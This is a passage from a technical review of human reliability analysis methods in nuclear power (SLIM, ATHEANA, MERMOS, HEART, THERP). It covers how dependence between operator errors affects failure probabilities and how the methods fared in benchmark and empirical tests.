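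The index only ranks actions, so the analyst needs at least two anchor tasks with known HEPs to turn it into a probability. Baweja and colleagues give the conversion as

log HEP = a × index + b

where the logarithm is to base 10. Suppose that one anchor has an index of 20 and an HEP of 0.1, and the other an index of 80 and an HEP of 0.001. Then −1 = 20a + b and −3 = 80a + b, which gives a = −1/30 and b = −1/3. An action with an index of 50 has a log HEP of −2, or an HEP of 0.01. The feedwater action, at 46.5, has an HEP of 0.013.

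The estimate is sensitive to the anchors. If the HEP of the worse anchor were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimate at index 50 would fall from 0.01 to 0.003. The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. In 1984, Embrey and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the probability of success instead of failure, which gives an HEP of 0.05 at index 50 with the original anchors. They defended the logarithm on the grounds that it fitted data, and left open whether another curve might work better.

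Known anchors are often unavailable, so Embrey and colleagues then have the judges estimate two probabilities directly. These are either for two of the tasks or for two imaginary situations, one with every factor as good as possible and one with every factor as bad as possible. The entire HEP then comes from judgement. The weights are also open to doubt. In an experiment with 21 tasks, the index tracked known HEPs better when the researchers weighted all factors equally than when they used the judges' weights. They suspected this was because they had collected weights for three broad groups of tasks instead of for each task.

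A weighted sum also lets good conditions compensate for bad ones. If the time rating in the example falls from 10 to 0, the index drops only to 45 and the HEP rises from 0.013 to just 0.015. But several people Baweja and colleagues interviewed said that too little time can outweigh everything else. The judges could give time a larger weight, but that weight would apply equally when there was time to spare.

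### ATHEANA: contexts that make error likely

The NRC (2000) developed ATHEANA partly to give analysts a structured way to look for unsafe actions and the conditions behind them. They start from the accident as the plant's designers and trainers expect it to unfold, then look for departures from it that could mislead a crew. These include failed instruments, several faults at once, and symptoms that resemble a more familiar event. An "error-forcing context" is a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes an unsafe action likely. The basic calculation for one such context is

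P(failure) = P(context) × P(unsafe action, given the context)

Analysts can often take the probability of the context from equipment data, but they usually rely on experts for the probability of the unsafe action. In a Japanese trial that Reer describes, a crew cooling a reactor by injecting water and letting it out through a relief valve might close the valve too early. The analysts gave a probability of 0.088 that one of three water-level gauges had failed, and of 0.5 that a crew with a failed gauge would close the valve. The product is 0.044, and a 0.1 chance that nobody corrects the mistake reduces it to 0.0044. A British analysis using HEART gave 0.02 for a similar error without modelling either a misleading gauge or recovery. Reer concludes from the comparison that analysts cannot neglect the misleading gauge.

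The American examples include the error made at Three Mile Island, stopping safety injection while the reactor is losing water. The probability depends on where the leak is:

| Cause of the leak | Probability of the misleading context | Probability of stopping injection in that context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pipe or vessel | 0.1 (the break is in or next to the pressurizer) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
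| Relief valve stuck open | 0.0001 to 0.001 (the valve falsely appears closed) | 0.1 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| Safety valve stuck open | 1 (this leak is always misleading) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reer also lists a Swiss analysis based on THERP and a French one based on simulator data and THERP, which both put the probability of stopping injection after a leak at about 0.00006. The ATHEANA figures are higher partly because the American analysts left out recovery, which the European analysts included. The plants and leaks also differed. But the European analysts were mostly estimating how often a crew would misapply a procedure under stress, whereas the American analysts assumed a leak that would make stopping the pumps look sensible.

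The search for contexts can miss ways of failing, just as a THERP tree can. In another American example, the crew cuts back the cooling water to the steam generators after the main supply has failed. The analysts considered one context, in which the crew was worried about overcooling (0.1) and several level indicators had failed (0.000001). They multiplied these two probabilities together and then by 0.5, which gave a failure probability of 0.00000005. Reer points out that this assumes crews almost never make the mistake when the indicators work. But at two American plants, Trojan and Davis-Besse, operators had reduced this kind of cooling with level indications available.

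ATHEANA's developers argue that skipping the search is also a gamble, because the analyst must then trust that an average error rate reflects the right mix of good and bad contexts. That is a fair reply to analysts who use a single normal context, but it does not justify assigning the remaining contexts zero probability. The search also takes a lot of work. The guidance on finding contexts is about 70 pages long, and some of the examples take up dozens of pages each.

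### MERMOS: stories of failure

EDF built MERMOS around a "mission", a function that the crew must restore or maintain, such as keeping safety injection running for the first hour after a leak. Analysts write as many stories as they can of how the crew might fail. They work backwards from the failure to the crew's way of working, then to the features of the situation that would lead a crew to work that way. They then assign a probability to each element of each story. Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, give the scale as 0.01 for very improbable, 0.1 for improbable, 0.3 for probable and 0.9 for very probable.

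The analyst multiplies the probabilities within a story, adds up the stories, and adds a small residual for failures that nobody imagined:

P(failure) ≈ residual + (p₁₁ × p₁₂ × …) + (p₂₁ × p₂₂ × …) + …

Reer reproduces the elements of two EDF stories about the safety injection mission. The probabilities below are only for illustration.

| Accidental stop | Probability | Deliberate stop | Probability |
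|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the pumps by mistake | 0.01 | The crew thinks there is enough water | 0.1 |
| The water-level reading is wrong | 0.1 | Pressure in the containment building rises sharply | 0.3 |
| The supervisor and safety engineer see the same reading | 0.9 | The safety engineer is absent or agrees with the crew | 0.3 |
| The crew follows the procedure step by step | 0.9 | The supervisor agrees with the crew | 0.9 |
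| The crew thinks there is enough water and leaves the pumps off | 0.3 | The crew is already thinking about a later objective | 0.3 |
| | | The crew concentrates on the containment building | 0.3 |
| | | The crew stops the pumps to reduce the leak | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.00024 | Product | 0.00022 |

With a residual of 0.0001, the failure probability is 0.00056. EDF's residuals range from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The products are correct only if the analyst judges each element assuming that the others in the story have also happened.

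MERMOS lies between the two styles because the analyst divides the story instead of the procedure. No element is a procedure step with its own error rate, and careful step-by-step work even contributes to the accidental stop. But the final number still combines smaller ones, which brings back some of the problems of decomposition. An analyst who describes the same events in more detail multiplies more numbers and may get a lower result. For example, ten elements that are all "very probable" have a product of only 0.35. The scale is also coarse, since moving one element from "improbable" to "probable" triples the probability of its story.

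Reer considers the residual a good idea because it allows for stories the list may have missed, though its size comes from judgement. He also notes that EDF had not published a fully documented example and that some elements, such as the accidental stop, might need a human reliability analysis of their own.

### How much rests on judgement

The most common objection to all four methods is that another analyst could reach a different number. Bell and Holroyd warn that two people using HEART could calculate very different HEPs for the same task, and that an analyst may count a condition twice if the description of the task type already implies it. Forester and colleagues found too little guidance on choosing HEART's task types and proportions. They also found that outsiders would have difficulty assessing MERMOS's HEPs without access to the experts who produced them.

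Defenders reply that the values in THERP's tables also rest largely on judgement, as Bell and Swain acknowledged. Le Bot thinks such generic figures are more useful as an agreed reference for comparing analyses than as a description of how people behave. Reer adds that analysts have used THERP's values for reading displays to estimate errors in decisions, without knowing whether those values apply to decisions.

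Both styles depend on judgement, but a plant can check step-level values by counting errors. An HEP for a whole event is harder to check because, as Embrey and colleagues concede, many events of interest in a risk assessment have never happened. However, a well-measured rate for skipped lines is of little use if the crew fails because it misunderstood the leak.

Advocates of ATHEANA and MERMOS also say their analyses explain more. Forester and colleagues agree that methods focused on context and causes of failure tended to produce richer accounts of what a crew might do, though the resulting HEPs were not always more accurate.

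### Judging a whole and judging its parts

A more specific worry is that people who judge an event as a whole forget some of the ways it can happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) gave a formal account of this in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, is

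P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If someone divides A into separate possibilities A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Listing the possibilities can remind people of ones they had forgotten or make the others more prominent. Suppose that "the pump is left unusable" has a support of 1 and "the pump is left usable" has 99, so the judged probability of failure is 1%. If the question instead lists "the operator skips a page", "the operator misreads a label" and "something else goes wrong", with supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the judged probability of failure rises to 2 / 101, or about 2%.

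The theory suggests that a quick judgement of a whole event will often be lower than the total for a list of its parts. The higher total is not necessarily more accurate, since a long list may give too much weight to remote possibilities. The theory also seems to conflict with the European benchmark exercise, where finer division came with lower estimates, but analysts can divide an event in two ways. Listing alternative ways to fail, any one of which is enough, tends to raise the total, while listing circumstances that must all occur together tends to lower it because the analyst multiplies their probabilities. A MERMOS analyst does both, adding the probabilities of alternative stories and multiplying those of the elements within each story.

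Some of the four methods are more exposed to this bias than others. HEART takes its starting probability from a table. In SLIM, the judges discuss the possible errors before they rate anything, although direct estimates for the anchors could still be too low. The risk is greatest in ATHEANA's final step, where experts judge the probability of an unsafe action as a whole, but by then they have discussed at length how it could happen.

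### Knowing what to fix

Defenders of HEART point out that its multipliers show a plant manager which condition to tackle, though the single number for the whole action may not. In the case with an HEP of 0.11, it would fall to 0.061 if the operator had full experience, to 0.032 if they saw the risk correctly, or to 0.018 if they did not need an opposite technique. HEART also includes suggested remedies for its error-producing conditions. Le Bot argues that users of THERP and similar methods have trouble showing the benefit of better training or organisation, because such changes hardly affect the generic error rates.

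The choice of method therefore affects which improvements an analyst can evaluate. A THERP tree could show which of the ten valves most needs a better label, but HEART would not. A MERMOS analyst could see that a separate water-level reading for the safety engineer would interrupt the accidental stop. If that lowered the chance of everyone seeing the same wrong reading from 0.9 to 0.1, the total would fall from 0.00056 to 0.00035. The separate reading would not affect the deliberate stop, in which the crew turns off the pumps to limit the leak.

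## How dependence between steps changes the total

The calculation for the ten-valve line-up treated errors at different valves as independent. If they are not, the probability that the line-up fails can change even though the error rate at each valve is still 1%. Suppose a plant has records of 1,000 line-ups, and each valve was wrong in ten of them, making 100 wrong valves in all. If no line-up had more than one wrong valve, 100 line-ups failed, or 10%. If the errors were independent, some line-ups had two or more, and about 96 failed, or 9.6%. If operators turned to the wrong page on ten occasions and set every valve wrongly each time, only ten failed, or 1%.

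The order reverses for two valves on parallel pipes, because the pump fails only if both stay shut. If the two errors never coincide, the pump always works. If they are independent, it fails once in 10,000 line-ups. If both errors always come from the same wrong page, it fails once in 100.

Steps are positively dependent when an error at one makes an error at another more likely. If each step's overall error rate stays the same, the errors are then concentrated in fewer attempts at the task. This lowers the total probability of failure when any single error fails the task, and raises it when failure requires several errors together, such as an operator making a mistake and a checker missing it.

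A step-by-step estimate therefore also needs a figure for dependence between steps, whereas a count of failed line-ups already reflects any clustering of errors. An expert who judges the whole line-up will allow for the wrong page only if they think of it.

### Limits on the total

Even without any information about dependence, the step HEPs limit what the total can be. If any one error fails the task,

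largest pᵢ ≤ P(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

with an upper limit of 1 if the sum is greater than that. If all the errors must occur together, the total cannot exceed the smallest of the HEPs, and it can be as low as zero unless the HEPs are very large.

In the earlier tree with three steps, the HEPs were 0.003, 0.01 and 0.003, so the total must lie between 1.0% and 1.6%. Dependence hardly matters there because one step is much more likely to fail than the others. It matters most in long tasks with no especially weak step. For the ten valves the limits are 1% and 10%, and for a hundred steps at 1% each they are 1% and 100%.

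The total reaches the upper limit only if the errors never occur together, which requires negative dependence. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives the example of an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to start the next one correctly. The 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, from Sandia National Laboratories, also notes that staff who discover an error often take extra precautions for a while. However, THERP's equations cover only positive dependence.

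Assuming independence is cautious for the ten valves, because it gives a failure probability of 9.6%, close to the maximum of 10%. It is dangerous for the parallel valves, where the true probability could be a hundred times higher than the estimate.

### THERP's five equations

If k is the HEP of a step on its own, each of THERP's five levels of dependence has an equation for the chance of failing at that step after failing at the one before it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single formula:

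P(failure after a failure) = a + (1 − a)k

where a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The Handbook also has equations for a success after a success, which make the chance of failing after a success (1 − a)k. The table shows the results for k = 0.01, including the totals for the ten valves and for the two parallel valves.

| Level | Degree a | Equation | Failure after a failure | Any of ten valves wrong | Both parallel valves wrong |
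|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 9.1% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 8.4% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 5.4% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Low dependence lowers the total failure probability for the ten valves by only half a percentage point, but it makes the loss of both parallel valves six times as likely. Slightly misjudging dependence therefore distorts the estimate much more when failure requires errors to coincide.

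In *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024), Hamza explains how analysts choose a level of dependence. They may assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure if the operator follows it properly, and they default to low dependence when they cannot be sure of zero. They use moderate dependence when two tasks are obviously connected, such as when a shift supervisor and an operator work together in normal conditions, and high dependence when one person strongly influences another. Complete dependence can arise when an operator skips a step that later steps rely on.

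When k is small, the choice of dependence level affects the estimate far more than k does. Under low dependence, cutting k from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the chance of a second failure only from 0.060 to 0.050. According to Hamza, THERP's developers intended this, because they regarded dependent behaviour as different in kind from independent behaviour. But once the analyst has decided that the steps are dependent, even a carefully measured HEP for the second step has almost no effect on the estimate.

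Herberger and Boring object that THERP's dependence equations can break the laws of probability. Suppose event A has a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.04. The chance of B given A is highest if B happens only when A does, and it is then 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057. THERP's equation for low dependence gives 0.088, and its equation for complete dependence gives 1.

The objection holds if 0.04 is the overall probability of B. Yang and Park instead define k as the probability the step would have if it were independent. Dependence may then raise the overall probability above k without contradiction. The analyst then has to know which of the two probabilities an HEP from a table represents. An error rate counted at a working plant is an overall rate and already includes errors that followed from earlier ones.

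### A checker who shares the operator's mistake

A checker who would miss 10% of errors when working independently of the operator misses (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%, under high dependence. At a valve with a 1% error rate, this raises the chance of an uncorrected error from 0.1% to 0.55%. If every valve in the line-up has such a checker and the valves are independent of each other, the total rises from 1.0% to 5.4%.

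In the three-step tree, a checker at step B cuts the total from 0.016 to 0.007. With high dependence between operator and checker, the total falls only to 0.011.

The miss rate also depends on who checks whom. Hamza suggests assuming low dependence when a supervisor checks an operator in a newly formed crew, which would give a miss rate of 14.5%. High dependence may be more appropriate when the operator checks the supervisor, because people tend not to question their superiors, especially under stress. The miss rate would then be almost four times as high.

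An analyst can also count dependence twice. The 1980 draft describes a calculation from the Reactor Safety Study of the chance that an operator forgets to reopen a valve after a monthly flush of the emergency injection lines and the error goes uncorrected. The analysts multiplied the 0.003 probability of the error by a 0.1 probability that the inspection was skipped or missed it, which gave 0.0003. Their 0.1 already allowed for dependence between the operator and the inspector, so raising it to 0.55 would apply the same correction again.

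In the line-up, dependence between the operator and the checker raises the total, while dependence between valves lowers it. If every error came from the wrong page and the checker either caught them all or missed them all, a 55% miss rate would give a total of 0.55% instead of 5.4%. An analyst who accounts for only one kind of dependence could therefore get a less accurate total than one who ignores both.

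### Twenty-five steps in a station blackout

The station-blackout simulation by Boring and colleagues shows how much the treatment of dependence can affect the total. Its step HEPs are not adjusted for dependence. The steps fell into two human failure events of about 25 steps each: failing to prepare the plant for shutdown after the loss of the grid, and failing to start backup power after the loss of the diesel generators. Boring and colleagues tried three ways of reducing each event's HEPs to one number. The table compares the results with the total for independent steps, which Boring and colleagues did not calculate.

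| Way of combining 25 steps | Loss of the grid | Loss of the diesels | When the figure would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 6.7% | 9.7% | Errors are unrelated, any one fails the event, and nobody corrects them |
| Maximum | 0.277% | 0.412% | Every error falls in an attempt that also fails at the worst step |
| Median | 0.277% | 0.407% | The steps have equal HEPs and their errors always coincide |
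| Mean | 0.277% | 0.407% | A single step decides the outcome, and each is equally likely to be that step |

For the loss of the grid, the total for independent steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00277)²⁵, or 6.7%, about 24 times the figures that Boring and colleagues report. They call the maximum "conservative" and recommend it mainly for screening, where analysts look for events they can safely ignore. But if any one error fails the event, the maximum is the lowest total possible given the step HEPs. The median and mean for the diesel event are very slightly below the maximum, so no pattern of dependence could produce them under that condition.

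Boring and colleagues prefer the median or mean because they are less sensitive than the maximum to a single unusual step. This supports choosing one summary of the 25 HEPs over another, but it does not show that any of these summaries equals the probability of failing the whole event. Boring and colleagues do not argue that the errors coincide. They describe the work as a first attempt and suggest checking the results against data rather than other analysts' estimates.

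They say they avoided the usual corrections because these inflate the total artificially. A program could inflate it by applying the equation for low dependence to every step, whether or not the previous step had failed. Each of the 24 later steps would then have an HEP of about 0.053, and the total would be 73%. If the program used that equation only after a failure, and the matching equation after a success, the total would be 6.4%.

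The 6.7% is probably too high as well, since many errors do no harm. In Bell and Swain's loss-of-coolant example, only nine of 27 possible errors would have defeated the safety systems. If a similar share of these 25 steps mattered, about eight, the total would be 2.2%. If the crew also caught nine in ten of those errors, it would be 0.22%. Harmless errors and recovery could therefore make the reported 0.28% roughly right, but an average of step HEPs accounts for neither.

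### Where the constants came from

The fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 did not come from measurements. Yang and Park write that THERP's developers chose them without a documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Hamza reports that the developers wanted values about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from independence to certain failure.

The developers acknowledged this in the 1980 draft, writing "we hope that others will verify our speculations". They recommended finding conditional probabilities from actual data wherever possible. If people have performed tasks A and B many times, an analyst can compare how often they fail at B after failing at A with how often they fail at B after succeeding at A.

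Yang and Park attempted something close to this. Their data came from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Professional operators had taken part in the same programme, but they made too few errors on the simplified simulator to be useful. For each pair of actions, Yang and Park counted the trials in which the first action failed (w) and those in which both failed (m). They then solved THERP's formula for the degree of dependence:

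a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

They published eight example pairs, with estimates from about 20% to 100%. Even the lowest is above THERP's 14% for moderate dependence. Taken at face value, this suggests that analysts who choose low or moderate dependence underestimate how often errors coincide.

The counts are very small, though. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. In the two pairs with estimates of 100%, the first action failed once in one pair and twice in the other, and the second action also failed each time. In the pair with the lowest estimate, the first action failed five times and the second failed after one of those, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. The eight pairs may also not be typical, because each had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have an estimate of zero.

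The value of k is also a problem. Yang and Park assumed that earlier errors had already affected every action in the experiment, so they could not measure an independent HEP. They instead used 0.001, the standard value for an action in SPAR-H. But the students failed at the first action of these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. If the independent HEP of the second action was 0.1, the lowest estimate of dependence falls from 20% to 11%, and if it was 0.2, the estimate falls to zero.

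Differences between students could also produce joint failures, because a weak student is likely to fail at several actions even if no error causes another. This still counts as dependence when calculating a total, but an analyst could not assume the same amount of dependence in a crew of experienced operators.

Yang and Park also used a regression to look for conditions associated with dependence. The estimated degree of dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, and 40 points lower when the type of task differed. It was 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of thinking, and they suggest that these pairs may be successive phases of one piece of work, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. Whether the two actions were on the same page of the procedure made no significant difference, which gives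 little support to the wrong-page explanation used here for the valves. The six conditions together explained 37% of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

### From steps to whole failure events

Boring and Joe explain that THERP originally used these equations to link the steps within a task. Analysts now use them mainly to link whole failure events, which Boring and Joe call a widespread misapplication.

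Dependence can raise or lower the total. Within a failure event, one uncorrected error is often enough to cause failure, so dependence usually lowers the total. Between events, the risk model usually combines failures that must all happen before an accident can occur, so dependence raises it. If three independent failure events each have a probability of 0.001, the probability that all three happen is one in a billion. With low dependence between successive events, it is 0.0000026, about 2,600 times higher.

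An analyst who uses a holistic method such as HEART or ATHEANA to judge each event as a whole still has to decide how the failure of one event affects the next. Dividing the task into steps can make this problem worse by creating more numbers to multiply. In the European benchmark exercise, some teams that divided tasks finely and accounted poorly for dependence obtained unrealistically low HEPs.

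Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence has different causes at the two levels. They regard it as normal between small steps, such as pressing buttons, but as the exception between whole failure events, where they ask the analyst to find a compelling reason for it. The usual reason is that the crew has misunderstood the situation and keeps acting on that misunderstanding.

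On this view, the analyst needs to know why the first event failed. An operator who understands the situation but turns the wrong switch is no more likely to fail at the next event, while one who has misdiagnosed a leak is probably more likely to fail until new information changes the diagnosis, which could come from an alarm, a colleague or a shift change. A long interval or a new crew makes dependence less likely but does not rule it out, since the whole organisation may share the mistaken belief.

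Whaley and Kelly also warn against correcting for dependence when performance shaping factors already account for it. If poor training has raised the HEPs of two events, the analyst has already allowed for that common cause. Higher HEPs do not by themselves make the two failures coincide, though. If only some crews are poorly trained, those crews will account for most of the joint failures, and multiplying the two average HEPs will still underestimate the probability that both failures occur.

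Their advice is hard to follow in an ordinary risk model because, as they acknowledge, the analyst often does not know why the first failure happened. It also differs from the NRC's 2005 guidance, *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG-1792). Hamza reports that, under this guidance, analysts start by assuming high dependence between failure events in the same sequence. That assumption is for screening, where a cautious value makes sense.

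More recent models are meant to represent directly why one failure affects the next. In a model the NRC published in 2021, the analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions, instead of rating what the two events have in common. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, propose replacing the preset levels with a network of conditional probabilities. They still describe dependence as a critical source of uncertainty, particularly in accidents such as a station blackout.

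### A floor under joint probabilities

Some analysts set a minimum probability for a combination of human failures. The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests that the joint probability of all the human failure events in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without a justification. The reasoning is that something outside the model, such as an operator's heart attack, could make several actions fail at once.

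For three events with a probability of 0.001 each, this floor is 10,000 times the joint probability under independence and nearly four times the joint probability under low dependence. Under moderate dependence, the calculated probability is 0.00002, which is above the floor, so the floor has no effect.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) gives arguments for and against setting a floor. A floor helps keep analysts from overlooking a potentially important sequence when they have wrongly assumed independence or divided the task so finely that the product is unreasonably small. It also allows for influences that HRA methods do not model, such as a poor safety culture. But neither 0.00001 nor the lower value of 0.000001 that some analysts use has a particular technical basis. Presley and colleagues think the original figure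 may have been meant to prompt analysts to check again for dependence, though many have treated it as an absolute limit.

An analyst who uses a floor can also count the same cause more than once. Suppose that failures 1, 2 and 3 together lead to an accident, and so do failures 1, 2 and 4. If the analyst gives each combination a probability of 0.00001, the total is 0.00002. But if the floor represents a single heart attack that would cause all four failures, the total should be 0.00001. With thousands of combinations, the excess can distort the ranking of risks. A floor also gives the same probability to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five, and the plant can't use it to decide what to improve.

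Presley and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the floor out of the main calculation and adding it afterwards as a test. If the floor does not change the decision, the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst writes out how the accident would unfold and considers whether the plant's procedures, staffing and alarms would prevent the failures from happening together.

### One event for a shared cause

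The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body, published a different approach in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, explain that the older procedure could require analysts to assess tens of thousands of combinations of failure events. In the new method, analysts put events into groups that a single cause could defeat, write an account of how that would happen, and add the shared cause to the risk model as an event of its own. If the shared cause has probability c and two failures otherwise have independent probabilities p₁ and p₂, then approximately

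P(both fail) ≈ c + p₁p₂

This model differs most from THERP's equations when many errors must coincide. In THERP, each step depends only on the one before, so a success ends the effect of earlier errors. Under high dependence, the chance that all ten valves are wrong is 0.01 × 0.505⁹, or 0.00002. If half of each valve's 1% error rate instead comes from using the wrong page, which affects all ten valves together, that chance is 0.005, more than 200 times as high. The chance that at least one valve is wrong is about 5.4% in both models.

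If the events in the group are similar enough, EPRI's analysts can estimate the probability of the shared cause by taking the lowest of the events' probabilities that the crew fails to understand or decide correctly. Otherwise they analyse the shared cause directly, using the same HRA method as for the individual events.

Thornsbury and colleagues analyze seven actions that protect the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, including stopping the pumps and starting an alternative supply of cooling water. The first approach gives a failure probability of 0.00014. In the second, the analysts found no missed alarm or misread instruction that would defeat all seven actions. The remaining possibility was that the crew would concentrate on the wrong problem, for which the method has a recommended value of 0.0005 when less than an hour is available. Multiplying the seven HEPs as if they were independent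 would give less than one in a trillion.

The two results are reasonably close, but the 0.0005 is a recommended value, not a measurement. EPRI started with a lower limit of 0.00001 for longer emergencies, raised it to 0.00005 because of the uncertainty, and multiplied that by ten for short emergencies, in which extra staff may not arrive in time. Thornsbury and colleagues leave choosing between the two results until they can be compared with other groups of events and with plant experience. They mention an incident at the H.B. Robinson plant, where a crew dealing with a fire overlooked the cooling of the pump seals.

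The model also includes a separate event for unidentified causes, which serves as the floor. This event appears alongside almost every human failure after the start of an accident, so the calculation can count it once instead of once per combination. However, adding a shared cause raises the probability of each single failure as well as that of the joint failure. For the most reliable of the seven actions, adding 0.0005 nearly doubles the HEP, from 0.00057 to 0.0011, unless the analyst reduces the original figure to compensate.

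Reviewers who examined the method in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws, but they asked for more documentation of the technical basis for choosing the groups. That choice determines which failures can coincide in the model.

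## How both styles did when tested on people

Advocates of THERP argue that its tables of error rates lead different analysts to similar and realistic estimates, while advocates of ATHEANA and MERMOS put more weight on understanding the situation. Some researchers have tested such claims by giving several analysts the same task and comparing their estimates. Others have compared estimates with counts of actual errors.

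### Fifteen teams and one power station

HRA specialists call the European benchmark exercise the Ispra study, after the Italian town where the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has its laboratories. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988). They analysed routine testing and maintenance of the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German reactor, using the plant's procedures, descriptions of its control panels and a video of the tasks. The exercise had three phases, and the organisers fixed more of the analysis in each one, according to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008).

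| Phase | What the organisers fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the background documents: each team chose its own events, method and data | Teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their results |
| 2 | Two failure events, which teams analysed mainly with THERP and SLIM | A wide spread of HEPs |
| 3 | One event, already modelled, so that teams only had to supply probabilities | A smaller but still considerable spread |

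The spread narrowed once the organisers supplied the model, so part of it had come from how teams divided the task. The rest came from how they chose the probabilities. Even in phase 3, teams using THERP looked up different tables, or different rows of the same table, so using the tables takes judgement, as the method's critics say. Still, THERP users agreed with each other more than users of any other method did, which gives some support to the claim that its results are repeatable.

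The agreement between THERP and SLIM is much weaker evidence, because some teams took the HEPs of their SLIM anchors from THERP. If both anchors were ten times too low, every SLIM estimate would also be ten times too low, and the two methods would still agree.

Fine division and neglected dependence could produce the unrealistically low HEPs that Boring and Joe describe, as an example with invented numbers shows. One of the events in phase 2 was failing to notice a faulty check valve. One analyst might treat noticing the fault as a single action with an HEP of 0.01. Another might divide it into missing one indication (0.05), missing a second (0.05) and a colleague missing both (0.1), then multiply these to get 0.00025, which is forty times lower. If the second analyst had assumed high dependence between each miss and the next, the result would have been 0.05 × 0.525 × 0.55, or 0.014.

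The finely divided analyses also tended to overlook the most important errors. Boring and colleagues suggest that the detail may have obscured significant actions, and note that some of it went beyond what the documents could support. This is rather weak evidence against the argument that dividing a task helps analysts find errors, because the exercise included no record of real operators' errors, so somebody had to judge which errors were important.

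The teams also analysed an emergency in which the plant lost its outside power and the operators had about 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. The organisers let the teams choose their own methods and models. Many teams used the Human Cognitive Reliability model for the diagnosis, and their results varied more than those of teams using THERP. Again, nobody could say which estimate was closest to the truth. The comparison also used single numbers without uncertainty bounds, so some estimates that looked different may have had overlapping ranges.

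### Estimates against counted errors

Zimolong, whose experiment Boring and colleagues also describe, did have an error rate to check the estimates against. He had 48 people run a simulated factory, where they had to shut down machines for maintenance before the machines broke. He varied whether people earned money for good work, whether they had an additional urgent task, and which of three levels of maintenance the machines needed, which made twelve versions of the job.

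Participants failed 2.9% of the time. SLIM gave an overall human error probability of 3.7%, and THERP gave 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on whether the analyst multiplied the basic value by two or three. All three estimates are within a factor of two of the observed rate, so the result favours neither method.

Zimolong's judges were much less successful at telling the twelve versions apart. Their ranking of the versions by difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the actual error rates, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only twelve versions, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about one time in five. In their SLIM ratings, the judges expected the additional task to matter most, but pay and the maintenance interval had larger effects. The THERP analyst could not estimate the twelve versions separately because the method did not cover the factors that distinguished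 them.

Zimolong's judges would have recommended removing the additional task, even though their overall estimate was nearly right. This matters for the claim that holistic ratings show a manager what to fix. However, the judges had no expertise in SLIM or in HRA generally. The definition of an error was also doubtful, because participants had a reason to keep a machine running to finish another part. Some of the breakdowns may therefore have come from deliberate risks rather than mistakes.

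Barry Kirwan's test used practising analysts and many more tasks. He took 30 tasks with known error rates from a database called CORE-DATA. All but one of the rates came from observation in plants or simulators. Thirty experienced assessors had two days to estimate the rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI (Justification of Human Error Data Information), another method from the British nuclear industry.

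On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate, and no assessor scored below 60%. This is a generous standard, since answering 0.01 for every task would meet it whenever the known rate was between 0.001 and 0.1. But the estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors also correlated significantly with the known rates, which nobody could achieve by repeating one number. The assessors' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

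Kirwan's results are the best evidence that analysts can estimate the chance of error in routine work roughly correctly. They support the use of HEART as well as THERP. HEART's estimates were somewhat more cautious than THERP's, and JHEDI's were the most cautious. The assessors were inconsistent where each method left them a choice. Those using HEART chose different generic task types, and those using THERP and JHEDI divided the tasks differently.

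The 30 tasks resembled maintenance more than emergencies, and Kirwan excluded tasks that require people to reason about an unfamiliar situation. The test therefore could not support or refute the main argument for ATHEANA and MERMOS.

Maguire tried HEART on aviation tasks such as landing and hovering. His team divided the flying task to find possible errors, then used HEART to quantify them. The estimates were within a factor of ten of rates from US Army accident records. Maguire had to adjust those records because pilots seldom report errors that cause no incident, so the reference rates were also partly estimates.

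### Fourteen crews in a simulator

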